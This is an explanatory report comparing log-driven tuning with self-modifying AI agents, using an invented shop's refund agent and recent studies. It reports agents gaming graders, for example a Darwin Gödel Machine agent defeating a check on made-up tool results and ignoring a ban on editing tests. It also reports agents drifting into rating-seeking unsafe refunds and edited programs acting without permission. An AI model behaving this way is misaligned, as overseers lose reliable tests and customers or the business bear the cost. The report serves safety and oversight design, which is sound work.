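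Another of their experiments closely resembles the invented shop. A simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of conversations and remembered the customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The exact timing is uncertain because each test had only ten requests, but the logs support this explanation. A shop that tested its agent once a month could take weeks to notice such a sudden change.

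Shao and colleagues also gave seven models handwritten histories in which a shortcut, such as reassuring patients without examining their symptoms, had earned good feedback. Leading models followed the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so the result shows how easily such histories can influence a model, but not how often they would form in normal use.

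To protect behaviour like this, developers have to write tests for it even if it has never failed. The invented shop could test how the agent handles requests for another customer's address, threats from customers who want a refund, and instructions hidden in an order note. The shop should run these tests after changes to the agent's memory as well as its code.

### Why old versions need new tests

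A version that was safe when developers tested it can become unsafe if the rules change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small programs that had to check permission before acts such as opening a file or using a customer's consent. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them cheaper to run. An independent record of each program's actions showed whether it had acted without permission and whether it had completed the work it was allowed to do, so a program couldn't pass by refusing everything.

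After one edit, the program saved the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when a local version number changed. It passed every test and used fewer resources. The researchers then introduced a rule that made permission depend on another grant elsewhere in the system. Someone could withdraw that grant without changing the local number, and the edited program would keep acting without permission. The original program, which checked every time, still worked correctly.

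Fix B in the invented shop has a similar weakness because the refund tool accepts any lookup from earlier in the conversation. If the shop later lets staff freeze suspicious orders, the agent could look up an order before staff freeze it and refund it afterwards, and the shop's existing tests would all still pass.

The editing model made a large difference. Under the new rule, 22 of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often failed to do permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

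The next experiment ran 48 searches with archives, built partly from the Darwin Gödel Machine's code. When the system kept the scores from before the rule change, it still selected unsafe programs in 22 of the 48, although each of those archives contained a correct program. When it retested the archive under the new rule and used the new scores, all 48 selected programs passed. Three of them still acted without permission on separate tests with new combinations of events, so retesting can miss failures that its tests don't cover.

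The choice of which versions to retest also matters. In a set of 72 searches, relying on the old scores again left 22 unsafe programs in use. Retesting only the versions chosen as parents for the next edit didn't change that number. Retesting the versions chosen for use reduced it to zero on the main tests and two on the new combinations. A developer who can't retest a whole archive should start with any version that might serve customers, including the one saved for a rollback.

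An acceptance test can also leave a faulty version in use after detecting the fault. Many loops keep the current version unless a candidate passes, which makes sense only if the current version is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had already failed and had two models each propose two repairs per program. Both repairs failed for six programs with GPT-5.6 Sol and eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the usual rule would have kept those faulty programs running. The system needs another option, such as an older version that passes the current tests, and should stop if it has none.

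Starting the repair from an older version can help too. After three other models had edited the faulty code for six rounds, 14 of the 42 programs were still unsafe, compared with one when the models edited the original program instead. Most of the difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder.

The edits still helped with these precautions in place. In the main experiment, programs that had to pass the full tests in every round finished fully correct and cost over 43% less to run on average. That figure leaves out the cost of testing, which could exceed the savings for a program that developers replace quickly. The programs were also small and correct at the start, and the researchers supplied new tests as soon as the rules changed. In practice, someone has to notice the change and write the tests.

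### What stays outside the editable part

These experiments suggest which parts of a system an agent shouldn't be able to edit. The table lists six, with examples from the invented shop.

| Part the agent can't edit | What this prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | A higher score from easier marking | Only staff can change the script that checks refund amounts |
| Hidden tests | Answers copied into the prompt or code | The proposer can't read the validation or test conversations |
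| Logs | False evidence reaching the grader | The payment service writes the payment records |
| Permissions | A higher score from extra powers | The agent can't remove the approval step above $100 |
| Acceptance rule | Weak changes passing a weakened test | The agent can't raise the limit on wrongly refused refunds |
| Power to stop | A faulty version staying in use | Staff can switch off payments without the agent's help |

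Hidden tests need protection from reading as well as editing. A proposer has to read some logs to diagnose failures, but it should work from copies and be unable to change the originals.

Protecting only some of these parts may not be enough, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score showed. The acceptance rule needs particular care in systems with an editable improver, because one bad change to the rule can let through many more. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that edits to the improver can alter the evidence, permissions and checks for later updates. It recommends testing whether the protections still hold when the system uses the edited improver again.

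The agent can be allowed to edit some safety code. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, protects the safety requirements, the evaluator and the scoring criterion, but allows changes to the safeguards that meet those requirements. Similarly, the refund agent could write a better date check, as long as people control the policy and the tests.

Developers also have to enforce the restrictions. The self-modification prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) forbids changes to tests and evaluation code. Such an instruction may prevent accidents, but one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine broke a similar instruction. Keeping the grader in read-only storage, as described earlier, is safer. Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that could evaluate the rest of the system and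 halt it.

### No new authority for new versions

A limit on an agent is worth little if the agent can create a successor without it. If the refund agent can't pay more than $100 without approval, its next version shouldn't be able to either, unless someone with the authority to change the limit agrees.

New abilities can increase an agent's power even if its listed permissions stay the same. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do anything the package can do. One proposed remedy ties the agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change cancels them until someone approves the new configuration. Applied strictly, this would require a new approval every time the agent saved a note. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) states the general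 principle that "creating capabilities must not confer authority" and recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, for a limited time.

Checking each version separately still leaves a gap when several versions run at once. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each inherits the full limit, the pair can spend 200, although neither has more authority than its parent. Their solution is to divide the authority instead of copying it. If the original limit is $B$ and the parent has already spent $s$, the limits $b_i$ of its successors must satisfy

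$$
\sum_i b_i \le B - s
$$

This applies to the invented shop's trial of Fix B, in which the old and new versions run side by side. Suppose the shop allows $2,000 of refunds a day and the old version has paid out $600 when the trial begins. The two versions have $1,400 to share. If the shop ends the trial when the day's total reaches $900, the restored old version gets the remaining $1,100, not a fresh $2,000. Zhu and Wang treat a rollback as creating a new version, so that restoring old code never restores money already spent or withdrawn permissions.

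Permissions can also combine in dangerous ways. If one version can read customers' addresses and another can send email outside the company, together they could send out the addresses without anyone having authorised it. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a single valid grant has to cover the whole action. When someone withdraws a permission from a version, that version's descendants lose it too, including any that were offline at the time. A separate service, out of the agents' reach, keeps the records and checks every protected action.

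Zhu and Wang prove that their system keeps to these limits, but the proof assumes that every protected action passes through the service and that the service's records are correct. A refund agent that could also log in to the shop's bank through a web browser could bypass the service. The prototype made the intended decision in all 32 prepared test cases with each of two ways of connecting it to agents. The tests didn't measure how well it would work in a company with many agents and many ways to act.

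### The cost of a fixed grader

If an agent can't edit its grader, it can't correct the grader's mistakes. Suppose the invented shop's policy allows late refunds for faulty goods, but the person who wrote the grader forgot this. An agent that correctly refunds a broken kettle after 40 days fails the test, while an agent that refuses the refund passes. The loop will then favour versions that refuse, and the more effective it is at raising scores, the more consistently the agent will refuse refunds it should give.

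Such mistakes are common enough to matter. As described earlier, faulty grading on CORE-Bench rejected correct answers, and OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject working solutions. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* also warns of evaluator drift, where the grader's standards change. This could happen in the shop if a provider updated the model that judges whether replies are truthful.

The agent can still help find these errors, even if it can't fix them. It could flag a test that seems to contradict the refund policy, and a person who knows the policy could decide whether to change the grader. If the grader changes, the shop would need to retest the current version and any older ones it might restore. The agent has no reason to report a test that passes bad answers, so staff would have to find those errors in their random samples.

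All this takes staff time and slows the loop. Fixed rules may also limit how much a self-modifying agent can gain. Zhang and colleagues write that the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed rules for its archive and its choice of parents might limit its ability to speed up its own improvement. They fixed those rules because a search that could also change them might need far more computation to reach the same results.

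## How the two approaches compare in gains, cost and risk

The invented shop can't use published scores to decide whether to keep tuning its refund agent from logged failures or let the agent rewrite itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) gained 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, and Self-Harness, the system by Zhang and colleagues, gained 1.5 to 21 points on its validation tasks from the same benchmark. But the two systems used different models, starting agents and budgets.

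### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would start both approaches from the same agent, with the same model and tasks. It would also need:

- the same total budget, including the model calls that write the edits;
- a test set that neither approach had used;
- several searches with each approach, because results vary between searches;
- a baseline that edits nothing and spends the budget on extra attempts.

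The baseline matters because every search runs the agent many times, and the agent can solve more tasks with more tries even if its harness hasn't improved.

No published study appears to compare failure-driven tuning with a self-modifying agent under these conditions. Researchers have run matched comparisons between self-modifying systems. Liu and colleagues gave the Mendel and Huxley-Gödel Machines the same starting agent and 200 evaluations each on Polyglot. The agent started at 50.8% and reached 93.2% with the Mendel Machine and 77.9% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) compares versions of Hyperagents on equal token budgets. Neither study includes an agent tuned from its logs by a fixed procedure.

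### The nearest head-to-head test

The closest comparison is in *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system never changes the agents' code. Each agent attempts one task, then reports on a forum what worked and what failed. Other agents support or challenge its claims, and a model condenses the surviving claims into notes for the next round. This resembles failure-driven tuning, but the system has no acceptance test for new notes.

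The researchers compared ten rounds of this system with the DGM and Hyperagents, using Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout. Each benchmark had 50 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost.

| Benchmark | Shared notes | Hyperagents | DGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 86.7%, $76 | 70%, $234 | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles) | 82.7%, $80 | 60%, $188 | – |
| Polyglot | 68.0%, $126 | 52%, $190 | 58%, $281 |
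| SWE-bench Pro | 64.0%, $208 | 42%, $431 | 54%, $713 |

The notes scored higher and cost less on all four benchmarks, but the scoring method probably favors them. The system drops a task from the pool once an agent solves it, so its score is the share of tasks solved at least once in ten rounds. Researchers usually score a self-modifying system by testing one finished agent, which is a harder test. If Wang and colleagues scored the rivals that way, some of the gap comes from the extra attempts.

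The scores for the competing methods also come from single runs, whereas the notes were tested in three. Ten rounds may be too few for self-modification to show its benefits, since the original DGM experiments produced 80 new agents. The result is still a reason to try notes first, because they are cheap and people can read them.

### Restricted and unrestricted editing

Shah and Kathrotia ran a more controlled test, though on a different question. They started every method from the same 142-line harness, used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent's model, and took the failures from the same 12 development tasks. They then tested the results on 40 SWE-bench Lite tasks that had not been used in any search, half of them from a second software project.

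| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Search rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 114,800 | 0 |
| Starting harness, best of three attempts | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 237,600 | 0 |
| Added prompt rules | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 60,500 | 24 |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 451,600 | 24 |
| Tested edits, one module at a time | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 46,700 | 100 |

Both kinds of code editing clearly beat the starting harness, but the experiment can't show which solves more tasks. With 16 successes in 40, the true success rate could be from about 26% to 55%, and the range for the unrestricted rewrite is almost the same.

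The difference in token use is much larger. The unrestricted rewrite raised the agent's step limit from 12 to 28 and left long tool results in the context, so each extra step used more tokens than the last. One run used over 2.8 million tokens. The module-by-module search also proposed a higher limit, of 18 steps, but the acceptance test rejected it because the validation score fell and token use exceeded a cap of 110,000. The edits that passed shortened old tool results and stopped the agent from finishing without a tested change.

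However, Shah and Kathrotia's restricted search differed from the unrestricted one in several ways at once. It edited one module at a time, used an acceptance test, had a token cap and ran about four times as many rollouts. A token cap alone might have removed much of the difference in cost. An outside model, usually Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote the edits for every method, and no method could change its own improver. The experiment therefore compares restricted with unrestricted editing, not tuning with self-modification.

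When the finished harnesses were moved to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, the module-by-module harness solved 15 tasks and the unrestricted one solved 12. A three-task difference is too small to show that restricted edits transfer better, but the module-by-module harness again used less than a quarter as many tokens as the unrestricted one.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question on more kinds of task. VeRO lets a coding agent edit another agent and evaluate it up to eight times. It records every version and blocks access to the test data. The researchers' March 2026 summary covers 105 runs on five benchmarks, and a later version of the paper added 15 runs with GEPA. The agents being improved all ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows five of the results, including those for TAU-Bench Retail, the retail tasks of τ-bench.

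| Editor | What it could edit | TAU-Bench Retail | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38% | 50% |
| GEPA | Prompts, tool descriptions and settings | 38% | 54% |
| VeRO's coding agent | Prompts, tool descriptions and settings | 42% | 54% |
| Claude Code with VeRO's tools | The whole harness | 39% | 55% |
| VeRO's coding agent | The whole harness | 55% | 61% |

Ursekar and colleagues attribute the seven-point gap between VeRO's coding agent and the text-only methods to the agent's broader changes. But Claude Code could also edit the whole harness, and it averaged only one point more than the text-only methods. Access to the code seems to help only if the agent uses it well. After the first round of edits, the coding agents tried prompt changes more than half the time.

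The size of these gains is uncertain because each average comes from only three runs per benchmark. On GAIA, where VeRO's agent benefited most from editing the whole harness, the researchers scored the final version on the same tasks they used to choose it. Scores on the two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and MATH, improved little with any editor, even when the researchers allowed 32 evaluations instead of eight.

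In another experiment, Ursekar and colleagues varied how much freedom the instructions gave the coding agent. Instructions that discouraged complex new tools and allowed only one change at a time produced steady but limited gains. Offering a library of design patterns led to higher peak performance but occasional large losses. In one run, a new verification tool helped an agent answer about five more of 87 GAIA questions but eight fewer of 45 simple factual ones.

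### Editing the harness or trying again

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared harness editing with extra attempts, a baseline that most studies lack. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark, and ran each method five times per task. For edits that applied to the whole set of tasks, they used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the system described earlier that records a prediction for each edit. The table gives averages for three models.

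| Method | Final answer correct, without access to the tests | At least one success in five, with access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness edited for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness edited for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

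In both settings, repetition did at least as well as editing. The researchers then ran AHE on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose a version and tested it on the remaining 34. The edited harness averaged 63.2%, the same as the starting one. With only 34 test tasks and two runs of each, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points. AHE also had half as many rounds as in its original experiment. But its original gain of 7.3 points was measured on the same tasks that guided its search, and this test suggests that much of it might not carry over to new tasks.

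These results seem to conflict with those of Shah and Kathrotia, who found that extra attempts didn't help and code edits helped a great deal. The difference is probably due to the starting harness. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the agent kept filling its context with large files and running out of steps, so another attempt failed in the same way. On Terminal-Bench, the agent already solved about two-thirds of the tasks, and many of its failures were probably chance mistakes that another attempt could avoid. It therefore makes sense to use extra attempts for chance failures and code edits for repeated ones.

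Extra attempts also add to the cost of every task, while a search is run only once. With five attempts per conversation, the refund agent would cost about five times as much to run for as long as it was in use. It would also have to draft its decisions and choose one before paying any refund. Without the correct answer to guide that choice, the gain would probably be closer to the four points in the first column of the table.

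Harness editing did better on long games. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar visual games, and the score depends on how much it completes and how few actions it needs. Wang and colleagues let agents rewrite their own notes, tools and procedures while playing. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score rose from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5, and with GPT-5.6 Terra, from 21.1 to 38.2. Editing only the notes gave 59.3 and 25.9 respectively, so a good part of the gain came from the other edits, which included writing a tool that compares successive frames of a game.

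This is the equal-budget result most favourable to self-modification, since the agents changed the harness they were using. But each set of edits served a single game, so the result doesn't show that an agent can improve itself for new tasks. The result also depends on the starting harness having room to improve. With its memory editing switched on, that harness reportedly achieves perfect scores on the same 25 games with Claude Opus 5.

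### Which models write good edits and which benefit

A central argument for self-modification is that a better agent will write better changes. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this argument by separately varying the model that wrote the edits and the model that used them. The edits covered prompts, memories and skills (written procedures).

The choice of editor made little difference. Across seven models, the average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks that call for written procedures, the best editor was Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the study. Its edits raised scores by 3.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6's raised them by 2.3. In one case, the two models wrote almost the same procedure, and both versions let an Opus agent complete a task it had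 failed.

The choice of agent mattered much more. The table shows each model's pass rate before any edits and with the edits made by the best of three editors.

| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% to 8.0% | 3.6% to 4.6% | 0.0% to 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% to 40.0% | 25.0% to 29.3% | 4.7% to 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% to 42.0% | 28.0% to 35.0% | 0.0% to 7.0% |
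| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% to 68.4% | 42.4% to 46.0% | 5.8% to 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% to 76.0% | 54.0% to 57.2% | 24.4% to 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% to 76.8% | 61.0% to 64.6% | 25.6% to 31.4% |

Each gain is the largest of three, so chance inflates it somewhat, which matters most for gains of two or three points. On the first two benchmarks, mid-strength models gained most. The strongest models had fewer failures left to fix, and the weakest often didn't use the help. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a written procedure in 25% of its runs, and a model acting as judge found that it followed the procedure in 14% of those. Opus loaded one in 96% of its runs and, according to the judge, followed it in 76% of those.

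Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend more on the model that does the tasks than on the one that writes the edits. If that holds generally, self-modification has less to offer, because a better improver would add little. But the study covers only text, and code may be harder to write well. In VeRO, where editors could change code, the average score was 59% with Claude Opus 4.5 as the editor and 52% with GPT-5.2-Codex. An improver can also get better without changing its model by learning procedures, as Hyperagents did.

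### The cost of finding and running a better agent

Tuning from logs can cost very little. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), a coding agent wrote a new prompt from a fixed pool of logs, without running the target agent again. The new prompt raised scores by an average of 16.6 points on four benchmarks, compared with 10.9 for GEPA with the same logs. On a telecom customer-service benchmark, the success rate rose from 19.2% to 39.2%. New runs can still be worth paying for. With a validation set and new runs of the agent, GEPA reached 46.7% on retail customer service, compared with 40.0% for the coding agent, although GEPA's results varied widely.

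The finished agent may cost more to run, even if the search was cheap. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) had coding agents improve other agents on five benchmarks, with instructions to keep any rise in running costs small. Costs still rose on three of the five. They fell by about a third on a mathematics benchmark and to almost nothing on ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks. On ALFWorld, nearly every search with the basic set-up removed the language model, leaving an agent of only ordinary code.

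If a search costs $F$ and lowers the cost of each task from $c_0$ to $c_1$, it pays for itself after

$$
n = \frac{F}{c_0 - c_1}
$$

tasks. Shah and Kathrotia's restricted edits saved about 68,000 tokens per task, and they calculate that this repaid their 100 search rollouts in under 100 tasks. If the new agent costs more to run, the search can pay off only through better results.

Suppose a search halved the refund agent's failures, from 120 to 60 a month. Over a year, 720 more conversations would succeed. Each extra success would cost about 28 cents if the search cost $200, and about $31 if it cost $22,000, like a DGM run on SWE-bench. The $31 figure may be too high, because refund conversations are probably cheaper to test than software repairs. Neither figure includes staff time for writing tests and reviewing changes.

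### The two approaches side by side

The table combines evidence from different experiments, so its two columns aren't a matched comparison. The tuning column includes systems in which a separate coding agent edits the harness by a fixed procedure.

| | Tuning from logged failures | Self-modifying agents |
|---|---|---|
| Editable scope | From prompts alone to the whole harness; the improver stays fixed | The agent's code and some of its improver in the DGM; the task agent and the agent that writes changes in Hyperagents |
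| Search cost | No new rollouts in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*; 100 in Shah and Kathrotia's restricted search | $281–713 for ten rounds of the DGM with Haiku 4.5; about $22,000 for its original SWE-bench run |
| Running cost | Fell by 59% with Shah and Kathrotia's restricted edits; rose on three of five benchmarks in *AGL-SKILL* | Less often reported; the DGM's best agents made several attempts per task |
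| Transfer | Improved results in 12 of 22 tests with other models in VeRO, and lowered them in nine | Good for the DGM agent from SWE-bench, poor for the one from Polyglot |
| Ease of review | Each edit can have a stated reason, but AHE's proposer named only 11% of the tasks that broke | Edits build on earlier ones, and the DGM's best agent had ancestors that scored worse than their parents |
| Worst failure | Saved strategies cut refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 54% in Shao and colleagues' tests | A DGM agent got a perfect score by defeating the check for made-up tool results |
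| Reversibility | Developers can restore the old harness, but not undo payments | Archives keep old versions, but relying on outdated scores selected unsafe programs in 22 of 48 searches |

An agent improved by either approach can exploit a weak grader or lose safe behaviour. The risk depends on who writes the edits, but also on what the agent can do and how well its tests cover those abilities.

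### Where each approach has the advantage

The best argument for giving an agent wide freedom is that it can find solutions nobody thought to list. A developer listing the allowed edits for the ALFWorld agent would probably not have included "remove the language model", and nobody told the agents in ARC-AGI-3 which tools to write. But a separate coding agent with a fixed procedure produced the ALFWorld result, so it supports broad access to the code more than self-modification.

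The argument specific to self-modification is that the improver may get better too. The DGM gained more when its improver could change, and the experienced improver in Hyperagents also helped on a new kind of task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that systems have improved their update procedures in limited settings but have not shown reliably accelerating improvement. Experiments have measured the benefit only over short periods, so a developer who pays for self-modification now may not get a long-term benefit.

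Bounded tuning makes it much easier to tell what each change did. If the invented shop releases Fix B alone and wrongful refusals rise, the developers know which edit to examine first. If the agent had made 40 edits to itself, they might have to test many combinations to find the cause. Limiting what an optimiser can edit also prevents some mistakes. One that can edit only the prompt can't remove the approval step for large refunds, though it can still make the agent refuse refunds that the shop owes.

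These limits can also exclude useful changes. On TAU-Bench Retail, VeRO's agent gained 4 points with text edits and 17 points when it could edit the whole harness.

Self-modification therefore makes most sense where:

- programs can grade the results cheaply and reliably;
- mistakes stay in a test environment;
- the agent still fails often;
- the improved agent will do enough work to repay a long search.

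Software tasks and games often meet these conditions, but the refund agent mostly doesn't. It already succeeds in 88% of conversations, its mistakes cost customers or the shop money, and only people can judge some of its replies. With 1,000 conversations a month, the shop would also struggle to confirm small gains in live use.

The shop could still benefit from a self-modifying agent without letting it serve customers. It could run the search on copied records, with no access to the payment service, and have developers read the best version's code for ideas. Many of the DGM's useful discoveries, such as better editing tools, would be easy to copy into another harness. If the search produced a better way to match orders with refunds, the developers could add that feature to the current agent and test it as they tested Fix B.
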